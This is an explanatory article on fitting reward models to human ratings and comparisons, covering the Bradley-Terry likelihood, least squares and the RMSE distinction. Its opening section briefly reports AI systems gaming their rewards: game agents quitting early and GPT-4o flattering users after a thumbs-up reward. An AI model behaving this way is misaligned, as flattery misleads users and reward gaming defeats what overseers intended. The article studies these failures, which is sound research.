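# Learning reward models from trajectory ratings: likelihood and squared-error objectives

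## Reward models, trajectory ratings and the two kinds of objective

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to the behaviour of an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or a chatbot, to represent how good people find that behaviour. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. This works for Pong, where the game keeps score, but much less well for most of what people would want from a machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to write either goal as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt tends to produce behaviour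 that fits the formula but isn't what the programmer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

A reward model lets an agent learn a task that people can judge but cannot define, such as cleaning a table. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the output of a neural network, the reward model, as if that output were the real reward. A person watches short clips of the agent's behaviour and answers a question about them. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the answers so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 human answers per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks came close to the performance of agents trained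 on the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the model predicted the reward for the rest.

The agent learns only from the reward model's output, not directly from the human answers, and it drifts towards whatever the model scores highly. Errors in the fitted model therefore affect the agent's behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to answers from the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it played the same volley over and over.

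Commercial chatbots provide larger examples. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. A reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had scored answers with those words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The models then began using the words even in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality.

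### Trajectories, clips and returns

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$: at each step, the situation the agent was in and what it did there. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory that a rater sees; most papers say "segment". The reward model $\hat r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, assigns a number to every state-action pair. Adding these numbers up over a trajectory or clip gives the predicted return:

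$$\hat G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, \hat r_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps when it is below 1, as in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Christiano and colleagues use a plain sum, which is equivalent to $\gamma = 1$. For a language model, the whole response is treated as the trajectory, and the reward model usually gives it a single number, so there are no per-step rewards to sum.

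A person rates the clip as a whole, but the agent trains on the rewards of single steps, and many different sets of step rewards add up to the same return. If a robot walks well for a second and then falls, a low rating doesn't show which part was bad. Learning that requires fitting the model to other clips too, in which the robot walks well without falling or falls without walking well first.

A rating is a judgement of one clip on a fixed scale. In Kharyal and colleagues' notation, the rater picks one of $n$ ordered rating classes, from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best); with three classes, the labels might be "bad", "neutral" and "good". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10. In a comparison, the rater judges which of two clips is better, or that they are equal. Christiano and colleagues also let raters declare a pair incomparable,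 and discarded those pairs.

### What ratings add and what they cost

Kharyal and colleagues argue that ratings capture information that comparisons lose. If a robot is lying on its back in two clips, a rater comparing them can at most record a tie, and two excellent clips would produce the same tie. Ratings distinguish the two cases, as 0 and 0 or as 2 and 2. The researchers add that a choice between two clips yields only a single bit of information, even though the rater has to watch both.

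Ratings also imply comparisons, since a clip in a higher class ranks above every clip in a lower one. Ninety-nine clips spread evenly over three classes give 3,267 ordered pairs (three pairs of classes, with 33 × 33 pairs of clips in each), though these pairs are far from independent evidence and clips within a class remain unordered. Language model developers use comparisons derived from ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference datasets that pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings, because no number of them shows whether the preferred clip is any good.

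The drawback of ratings is that raters must rely on their own sense of the scale. Kaufmann and colleagues write that feedback on a single item "lacks any grounding", whereas in a comparison each clip is a reference point for the other. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose how many rating classes to use, they chose between 4 and 12, and some put just one clip into a class. A 3 from one participant is therefore hardly comparable to a 3 from another.

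One person's use of a rating scale also changes over time. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), annotators scored the sentiment of words and phrases from −4 to 4, then scored 180 of the terms again minutes to days later. When an annotator's two scores differed, the average difference was 1.27 points, and inconsistency grew with the time between them.

The best-controlled measurement comes from art evaluation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating, using the same criteria. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (which is 1 when all the rankings coincide), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings per criterion, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement is still higher for comparisons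 when the number of judgements is equal.

The comparisons had no fixed scale. Zhao and colleagues converted them into scores from 1 to 5 by two statistical methods, using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors. The two sets of scores differed by 0.157 points on average with the anchors and by 0.282 without them. Judging the aesthetics of paintings is different from judging a walking robot, but comparisons give the order and ratings give the level because of what people are asked in each case, and there is little reason to think this is specific to art.

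Ratings and rankings may not be noisy measurements of the same underlying opinion. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for responses from language models. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct rankings 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators.

Practitioners have mostly used comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Lambert says the common practice for language models is to train on rankings and keep ratings as side information. The case for ratings in robotics is more recent. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) based a method solely on judgements of single clips, and Kharyal and colleagues build on that method.

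### Two ways to fit a model to the answers

A likelihood objective starts from a model of the rater, that is, a formula that turns predicted returns into a probability for each answer the rater could give. Fitting means choosing $\theta$ so that the answers people did give come out as probable as possible, or equivalently making this loss small:

$$L_{\text{likelihood}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(\text{answer}_i)$$

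If the formula gives an answer a probability of 0.9, that answer adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The usual formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip to another is a logistic function of the difference in their predicted returns. For ratings, White and colleagues devised a formula that gives each rating class a probability.

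A squared-error objective does without an explicit rater. It treats the answer as a number $y_i$ and asks the predicted return to land on it:

$$L_{\text{squared}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat G_\theta(\tau_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

*RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents a toolkit for experiments with human feedback, offers squared error as the simple choice for numeric ratings and points to other losses for comparisons. The squared-error and likelihood objectives overlap, because minimising squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood of a rater whose scores are normally distributed around the predicted return with constant variance. This assumption rather poorly describes someone choosing between "bad", "neutral" and "good", and it causes most of the problems with using squared error on ratings.

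Rating classes are ordered labels, but squared error treats them as quantities. It assumes that "good" is exactly as far above "neutral" as "neutral" is above "bad", which no rater has said. Suppose a person privately values three clips at 0, 1 and 10, and rates them 0, 1 and 2. A reward model that reproduced the private values perfectly would have a mean squared error of 64/3, or about 21, while a model that output 0, 1 and 2 would have an error of zero. The second model has overfitted to the scale, because it matches the ratings but not the person's values. The problem gets worse when a dataset combines raters who use the scale differently, because the model can lower its error by learning which rater rated which clips.

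Fitting only the order avoids this, but the scores may then carry no information beyond the order. Some ranking losses do not change under any transformation that preserves the order, so predictions of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 do exactly as well as 0, 1 and 50. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) gives this as the reason good ranking systems do poorly when their scores need to be meaningful. As Lambert notes, the Bradley-Terry likelihood also stays the same when a constant is added to every score, but it changes when the gaps between scores are stretched.

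The gaps between predicted returns affect which risks an agent takes, because it maximises expected return. Suppose one action always leads to the neutral clip, and another leads to the bad or the good clip with equal probability. If a reward model predicts returns of 0, 1 and 2 for the bad, neutral and good clips, the two actions have the same expected return. If it predicts 0, 1 and 10, the gamble has an expected return of 5 and is the better choice. If it predicts 0, 1 and 1.1, the gamble has an expected return of 0.55 and is the worse choice. All three models rank the clips in the same order, but they would train three different agents.

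### rMSE and RMSE

Kharyal and colleagues call their loss the *ranking* mean squared error, or rMSE. This abbreviation is easily mistaken for RMSE, which usually stands for *root*-mean-square error, a different measure equal to the square root of $L_{\text{squared}}$.

RMSE compares predicted returns directly with the scores people gave. Taking the root expresses the error in the units of the rating scale and does not change which model has the lowest error. The ranking mean squared error has no root. It replaces each predicted return with its soft rank, a smooth approximation of the clip's position in a sorted list, and averages the squared differences between these ranks and the rating classes. This is a squared error that fits an order, so the division between likelihood and squared-error objectives does not exactly match the division between fitting an order and fitting a scale.

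### Three clips and two models

A small example makes the contrast concrete. A rater watches three clips, A, B and C, and rates them 0, 1 and 2. Two reward models give them these predicted returns:

| Clip | Human rating | Swapped model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The swapped model matches two of the three ratings exactly but ranks B above C. An agent trained on it will learn to choose neutral behaviour over good behaviour, and more training will only reinforce this. The narrow model matches one rating and ranks the clips correctly, but its scores for the worst and best clips differ by barely a fifth of a point.

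In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved for language models that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the agent is likely to produce, even if it ranks them accurately. The time the agent needs for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the rewards raised to the power −1/3. The narrow model's returns are the human ratings divided by ten, so their variance is a hundredth as large, and the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long as with the ratings themselves, other things being equal.

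But multiplying the scores by ten fixes that completely, and researchers commonly normalise a reward model's outputs before training on them, as Razin and colleagues do in their experiments. Normalising would not help a model whose scores are widely spread overall but bunched together where the agent currently operates. Multiplying the swapped model's scores by a positive number or adding a constant cannot put its B below its C.

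The swapped reward model scores better than the narrow one on some widely used objectives, even though the narrow one seems clearly better for training an agent.

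## Least-squares fitting to expert scores

In the simplest squared-error method, an expert watches whole trajectories and scores each one, and a regression then finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to those scores. *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) applied this method to spoken dialogue systems and called it distance minimisation. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) later developed a theory for it. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) analysed it under different assumptions and tested it on a navigation task.

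Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming the demonstrator is close to optimal. With scoring, the expert instead rates trajectories, which can come from anywhere, including a bad policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) or the logs of a system already in use. The expert only has to recognise good behaviour, which in diving or cooking is a much more common skill than producing it.

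### From scores to step rewards

Both 2016 papers assume that the reward is linear in a set of features. Each state $s$ has a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s)$, such as how much of a patch of ground is road, and the reward model is a weighted sum of them, $\hat r_\theta(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The weights do not change from step to step, so they can come outside the sum over steps:

$$\hat G_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta^\top \phi(s_t) = \theta^\top \mu(\tau), \qquad \mu(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)$$

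The predicted return is therefore linear in the summed features $\mu(\tau)$, with the same weights as the step reward. Fitting these weights to the scores also gives the reward for every step.

Let $M$ be a matrix with one row $\mu(\tau_i)^\top$ per trajectory, and $y$ the column of scores. The mean squared error is $\frac{1}{N}\lVert M\theta - y\rVert^2$. Its gradient is zero when $M^\top M\theta = M^\top y$, which gives ordinary least squares:

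$$\hat\theta = (M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top y$$

Suppose a robot is either upright or fallen at each step, and rewards are not discounted. An expert gives a score of 8 to a clip with eight upright steps and two fallen ones, and 3 to a clip with three upright steps and seven fallen ones. The only solution is a reward of 1 for an upright step and 0 for a fallen one. The fit can determine both rewards, even though the expert scored only whole clips, because the clips mix the two states in different proportions.

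If every clip had five steps of each kind and scored 5, any two rewards that add up to 1 would fit perfectly, and the matrix $M^\top M$ would have no inverse. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the sum of squared errors:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = (M^\top M + \lambda I)^{-1} M^\top y$$

With a small $\lambda$, the ridge solution gives each state a reward of about 0.5. That default is reasonable, but it comes from the penalty, not the expert. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) use the ridge formula with the simplest possible features, the number of times each state-action pair occurs in the trajectory. They prove that the estimate is accurate for the combinations of pairs that the agent has visited often.

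Burchfiel and colleagues note that a unique solution needs at least as many linearly independent trajectories as features. When they have fewer, they use LASSO, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero. Neural networks have no closed-form solution, but gradient descent can minimise the same loss. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* fits a six-layer network this way, using ratings as targets for the summed rewards of clips of up to 50 steps.

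### What the proofs guarantee

El Asri and colleagues assume that each score equals the true discounted return plus random noise that averages zero, and that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the fitted model's expected squared error on scores exceeds the best possible. Their first theorem bounds the error in the step rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r^*(s) - \hat r_\theta(s))^2\bigr] \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\,\Delta$$

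Here $r^*$ is the expert's true reward, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$ over the states of interest. The denominator $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\mu(\tau)\mu(\tau)^\top$ over trajectories. It is close to zero when two features nearly always rise and fall together, and exactly zero for the robot that is upright for half of every trajectory. In that case, the bound correctly places no limit on the error.

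For ordinary least squares, $\Delta$ is proportional to $d/N$, the number of features divided by the number of trajectories, and grows with the variance of the noise. Quadrupling the number of scored trajectories therefore halves the typical error in the rewards. A second theorem bounds the agent's squared loss from training on the fitted reward. This bound has the same form, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and by a factor that accounts for how far the policies stray from the states where the reward error was measured.

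Burchfiel and colleagues make no assumption about where the trajectories come from or whether the scoring noise averages to zero. Let $\delta$ be the expert's largest scoring error and $e$ the largest gap between a fitted return and a given score. If the average summed features of both the truly optimal policy and the learned policy lie in the convex hull of the scored trajectories' summed features, the learned policy falls short of the optimum by at most $2(\delta + e)$. For example, if rounding to whole points is the only scoring error and every fitted return is within half a point of its score, the loss is at most 2 points.

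This bound doesn't improve with more data, but it covers a scorer with a consistent bias, which the El Asri analysis excludes. The condition on the range matters in practice because an agent that optimises a reward tends to produce behaviour more extreme than anything the expert scored. Outside the range, the error bound for a policy's value becomes $\alpha(\delta + e)$, where $\alpha$ measures how far the fit has to extrapolate and is large for such behaviour.

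One way to fill such gaps would be to produce trajectories with chosen features and have the expert score them. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with a given feature total is strongly NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely, but their construction works only for policies that always take the same action in a given state. If the policy may randomise, as their definition allows, linear programming solves the problem.

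Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, drop the linear assumption. They consider any finite class of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the true one, and scores that equal the true total reward exactly. With probability at least $1-p$, the fitted reward misjudges the expected return $J(\pi)$ of any policy $\pi$ by no more than a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/p)}{N}}$$

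where $H$ is the number of steps. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and the data-collecting policy reach the same state-action pair at the same step. Earlier analyses used the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks one of two actions at random for 20 steps, and the actions do not affect the next state. A policy that always picks the first action produces each of its state-action pairs twice as often as the data do, but its whole sequence of actions about a million times as often. Least squares needs data in proportion to the first number. Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it does not favour scores over comparisons.

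### Experiments with noisy scores

El Asri and colleagues first tested the method on 50 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and 5 actions. A random agent produced trajectories of about 100 steps. The true returns lay between 0 and 10, and the simulated expert scored each trajectory by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its return and rounding to the nearest whole number. As the number of trajectories grew from 100 to 1,000, the loss from using the fitted reward fell towards zero. When the researchers used 500 trajectories and raised the noise to a standard deviation of 5, half the scale, the loss grew and varied more from run to run.

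Two algorithms that learn from demonstrations alone, Projection and SCIRL, matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally often enough. With 300 trajectories, this meant acting optimally in about 60% of states for Projection and about 40% for SCIRL. With 500 trajectories, these figures rose to about 80% and 55%. Scoring is thus worth the expert's time when the recorded behaviour is poor, and more so when there are more trajectories.

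The dialogue experiment used people's ratings indirectly. Users of an appointment-booking system had rated 1,734 conversations from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues fitted an ordinal logistic regression to these ratings, a model that treats scores as ordered labels and estimates where raters switch from one to the next. They used this model to score simulated conversations, then fitted step rewards to those scores by least squares. With 1,500 scored conversations, the trained system reached an estimated satisfaction of 8.45, against 8.27 for a handcrafted one. Conversations shortened from 6.5 turns to 4.8, while task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79.

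The improvement is small, and it was measured with the same kind of satisfaction estimate that the system was trained to increase. No users rated the new conversations. The regression also used the output of a likelihood model for ordered labels rather than the human ratings themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about regressing on raw ratings.

A better fit to the scores need not produce a better agent. In 2013, El Asri and colleagues compared distance minimisation with a method that estimated the value of each dialogue state and rewarded moves to better ones. Both methods learned from 600 simulated dialogues. On other dialogues, the rank correlation between predicted and given scores was 0.84 for distance minimisation and 0.81 for the state-value method. However, the agent trained with distance minimisation scored 0.06, while the agent trained with the state-value method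 scored 0.13. An agent that received the entire score at the end of each dialogue got 0.01. The margins of error were about ±0.1, so the ordering of the agents is uncertain.

Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and labelled them by hand with rewards from 10 for road to −10 for trees. A simulated expert scored random walks across the image. To test robustness, they multiplied each score by a random factor, which ranged from 0 to 2 in the noisiest condition. Even then, nine scored walks were enough to learn a policy almost 80% as good as the optimal one. With about 63,000 image features and LASSO, 30 walks with exact scores produced a policy more than 88% as good as the optimal one, but performance fell noticeably once the random factor could change a score by more than about an eighth.

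These fractions somewhat overstate how well the method performs, because Burchfiel and colleagues shift all rewards so that the lowest is zero before computing them. After the shift, an agent that stood still on grass would earn 11 points a step, compared with 20 on the best road.

One of their tests approximated human ratings by sorting the scores of 30 walks into a few evenly spaced bins. Even with five bins, the resulting policy averaged above 0.8, so coarse scores alone do little harm. But these bins had equal widths, while a person's "bad", "neutral" and "good" may cover ranges of different widths. The simulated ratings in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also come from equal-width bins, with added Gaussian noise. As the noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both lost much of their correlation with the true reward. This test hardly put squared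 error at a disadvantage, because equal spacing and Gaussian noise fit its assumptions well.

### With and without the root

On a full dataset, the mean squared error (MSE) and its root, the RMSE, favour the same model. The root changes only the length of the gradient, not its direction:

$$\nabla\,\text{RMSE} = \frac{\nabla\,\text{MSE}}{2\,\text{RMSE}}$$

Taking the root makes the gradient smaller when the RMSE is above 0.5 and larger when it is below 0.5. Close to a perfect fit, the gradient of the MSE approaches zero but that of the RMSE does not, so plain gradient descent may jump back and forth across the minimum, as Frank explains on the PyTorch forum. At exactly zero error, the derivative of the root is infinite and the program returns "not a number". The usual remedy is to add a tiny constant under the root, as described in another thread there, *RMSE loss function*.

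Training on RMSE can give different results from training on MSE when batches are small. Neural networks usually train on a few examples at a time, and the average of the batch RMSEs is not the RMSE over the whole dataset. With one clip per batch, the RMSE is the absolute error, so training minimises the mean absolute error, for which the best single prediction is the median score rather than the mean. If three raters give the same clip 0, 0 and 6, training on MSE leads to a prediction of 2, and training on one-clip RMSE leads to 0. The discrepancy shrinks with larger batches. MSE avoids it because the average over equal-sized batches is the average over the dataset.

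The same averaging can distort reported results. In *Problems about RMSE and MSE*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, a user traced a mismatch between the two measures to software that averaged the RMSEs of individual batches. None of this concerns the ranking mean squared error of Kharyal and colleagues.

### The rater implied by squared error

Suppose a rater perceives a trajectory's return correctly, up to an error drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports the result. Minus the log of the probability density of a score $y_i$ is then

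$$-\log P_\theta(y_i) = \frac{\bigl(y_i - \hat G_\theta(\tau_i)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\bigl(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr)$$

If $\sigma$ is the same for every score, the second term is constant and the first is proportional to the squared error, so least squares maximizes the likelihood under a particular model of the rater.

The value of $\sigma$ doesn't affect the plain least-squares solution, but it does affect the ridge penalty. If the weights $\theta$ have a normal prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the most probable weights are the ridge solution with $\lambda = \sigma^2/s^2$. A noisier rater therefore calls for a stronger penalty, which makes the fitted rewards vary less. If raters differ in reliability, the likelihood weights each rater's squared errors by $1/\sigma^2$, using that rater's own $\sigma$, whereas ordinary least squares weights all raters equally. Under the likelihood,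 a rater with twice the standard deviation counts a quarter as much.

Hodson (2022) argues in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that neither measure is inherently better, because RMSE is optimal for Gaussian errors and MAE for Laplacian ones, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. Someone who trains on RMSE with very small batches has therefore shifted the assumed distribution of rater errors from Gaussian toward Laplacian, probably without meaning to.

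A Gaussian rater model fits continuous scores fairly well but fits rating classes badly. With classes 0, 1 and 2, it gives positive density to ratings such as 1.4 or 3, which nobody can give. If a clip's true return is 5, the rater can still only answer 2, so a reward model that correctly predicts 5 incurs a squared error of 9. A rater model with a cut-off for the top class could give that same answer a probability near 1.

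Choosing between squared error and Bradley-Terry therefore means choosing a model of the rater and the kind of question the rater answers. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) compares the two. It models a score as the item's quality plus Gaussian noise. It models a comparison using the difference between two items' qualities, with either Gaussian noise (the Thurstone model) or a logistic probability (Bradley-Terry). As judgements accumulate, the best achievable error shrinks at the same rate for scores and comparisons, so which is better depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

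Shah and colleagues measured that noise by giving online workers seven tasks and converting their numerical answers into comparisons. For distances between cities, 46% of the derived comparisons were wrong, against 17% when people compared directly. For ages in photographs, the error rates were 17% for derived comparisons and 13% for direct ones. For the originality, clarity and relevance of advertising taglines, the researchers could measure only disagreement, which was 31% for derived comparisons and 29% for direct ones. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one privately and subtracting. A single noise level estimated from scores would misdescribe their comparisons, in some tasks badly.

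### Scoring the three clips

The ratings in the running example are 0, 1 and 2. The swapped model predicts 0, 1.0 and 0.6, so its only error is 1.4, on clip C. The narrow model predicts 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so it has errors of 0.9 and 1.8.

| | Swapped model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| RMSE | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| Order correct? | No | Yes |

The narrow model has a clearly higher RMSE than the swapped model, although it ranks the clips correctly. Its errors come entirely from the choice of units. The researcher used 0, 1 and 2 to stand for "bad", "neutral" and "good", but could equally have used 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With those numbers, and the same rater, clips and models, the narrow model would have an RMSE of zero and the swapped model 0.57.

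Normalising the ratings to run from 0 to 1 does not fix the problem, because the swapped model still has the lower error, 0.37 against 0.52. Its error is higher only when neighbouring classes are less than about 0.39 apart. A better repair is to rescale each model's predictions with the multiplier and constant that fit it best before comparing them. The narrow model's RMSE then falls to zero, while the swapped model's falls only to 0.66. Rank correlation, which El Asri and colleagues reported in 2013, also avoids the problem, since it is 1 for the narrow model and 0.5 for the swapped one.

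With enough training and no penalty, fitting would not stop at the narrow model, since multiplying its weights by ten removes the error completely. But suppose each clip consists of one step in a state of its own. Ridge regression then divides every rating by $1+\lambda$, so $\lambda = 9$ produces exactly the narrow model. Gradient descent that starts from zero passes through the same model on its way to the full ratings. A researcher who chose between models by their RMSE on held-out clips could therefore reject a well-ordered model because it was trained with a strong penalty or for a short time.

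Rescaling expert scores corrects their units but not their relative spacing. If an expert privately values three trajectories at 0, 1 and 10 but rates them 0, 1 and 2, no multiplier or added constant can recover the values from the ratings. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) defends regression on the grounds that ratings can carry scalar meaning, which they do when the expert uses equal steps.

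## The Bradley-Terry likelihood for pairs of clips and its coefficient

Least squares takes the spacing of a rating scale at face value. The Bradley-Terry model instead starts from choices between two clips, whose probability depends on the gap between the predicted returns:

$$P_\theta(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \hat G_\theta(\tau_1)-\hat G_\theta(\tau_2)$$

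Here $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ means the rater prefers the first clip. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large a gap must be before raters reliably notice it. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Elo system in chess uses the same formula with $\beta = \ln 10/400$, or about 0.0058, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The unit is arbitrary, since changing it and adjusting $\beta$ to match would give the same predictions.

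### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues write the formula without a coefficient, which sets $\beta$ to 1. Their undiscounted sum of rewards treats the rater as indifferent to when in the clip something good happens, a fairly harmless assumption for such short clips. The reward model then minimises the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \bigl[\mu_1 \log P_\theta(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu_2 \log P_\theta(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\bigr]$$

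The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the rater prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the difference in returns, $\Delta$, is zero. Near that point the loss is approximately $\ln 2 + \beta^2\Delta^2/8$, so it behaves much like a squared error on $\Delta$ with a target of zero.

Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks to nothing as the gap grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time:

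$$\tilde P_\theta = 0.9\,P_\theta + 0.05$$

Every answer now has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, and no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain formula, an answer changes the model more when the model's prediction contradicts it more strongly. With the allowance, this effect fades when the contradiction is extreme, as if the answer were a rater's mistake. This protects the model from careless raters, but it also slows correction when the rater is right and the model is badly wrong.

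Before the agent trains on the predicted rewards, Christiano and colleagues shift them to a mean of zero and rescale them to a fixed standard deviation, which is 1 for the robotics tasks and 0.05 for the Atari games, according to their appendix. They do this for convenience, and could equally have adjusted the agent's learning rate and its entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting unpredictably. They usually train three networks on different random samples of the raters' answers, normalise each network's predictions separately and average the results. The raters see the pairs on which the networks disagree most.

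The method also works for behaviour that has no ready-made reward function. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat.

### Comparisons against exact scores

Christiano and colleagues also tested squared error. In their "target" variant, a program gave each clip's true total reward, and they fitted the reward model to these totals by mean squared error. In the standard version, the program reported only which of two clips had the higher total. The robotics results average five runs with 700 labels each, and the Atari results average about three runs with 5,500.

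On the robotics tasks, the researchers found that predicting comparisons "worked much better than predicting scores". On Atari, the two objectives often performed quite differently on the same game, but neither was consistently better.

They suggest that regression struggled on the robotics tasks because the rewards vary widely in scale. If two early clips have true totals of 1 and 2 and a later clip has a total of 100, predicting 95 for the later clip adds 25 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for the two early clips adds only 2. Regression therefore mainly fits the large totals. For Atari, the researchers clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign. They considered this unsuitable for the robots, where the size of the reward matters.

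This explanation fits both sets of results, but the researchers offer it only as likely and report no test that would isolate it, such as standardising the robots' scores before the regression. The result is still notable because squared error did worse on the robotics tasks even though the scores were exact, with none of the noise or inconsistency of human scoring.

The experiment is weaker evidence about human ratings. A rater choosing among three classes cannot give a score of 100, so a scale that grows during training is no longer a problem. Uneven spacing between classes and inconsistent raters are still problems, and the experiment included neither.

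### What the coefficient does

Suppose that the rater prefers the first clip. The loss for this answer and its gradient are

$$\ell = \ln\bigl(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\bigr), \qquad \nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,(1-P_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

Each answer pushes the preferred clip's return up and the other clip's return down, with a strength of $\beta$ times the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer.

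When $\beta$ is very small, all the probabilities are close to ½, and the loss for each pair has a gradient of magnitude about $\beta/2$ with respect to the gap $\Delta$, whether or not the model already ranks the pair correctly. The loss is then approximately $\ln 2 - \beta\Delta/2$, so the fit maximises the sum of the gaps, and a huge gap on an easy pair can make up for the wrong order on a difficult one.

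When $\beta$ is very large, the loss is approximately $\beta\max(0, -\Delta)$. Correctly ordered pairs then add no loss, however small the gap, and wrongly ordered pairs add loss proportional to the gap. The model describes a rater who chooses at random as $\beta$ approaches zero, and one who never makes a mistake as $\beta$ approaches infinity.

The formula contains $\beta$ only as a multiplier of the returns, so doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Comparisons, however many there are, therefore determine only the product $\beta\hat r_\theta$ and can't distinguish a careful rater who sees small differences from a careless rater who sees large ones. If the reward model can produce rewards of any size and trains until it converges, changing $\beta$ only rescales the rewards, and normalisation removes the difference before the agent receives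 the rewards. For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the coefficient out of most of their analysis in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step also leaves the likelihood unchanged when the clips being compared are equally long. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but the added constant can reverse the task if an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal. As Knox and colleagues point out, an agent that loses 1 point per step will hurry to the goal, but if 2 points are added to each step's reward, it gains 1 point per step and will avoid the goal for as long as possible. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes, though they did so because the moment an episode ends can reveal the task.

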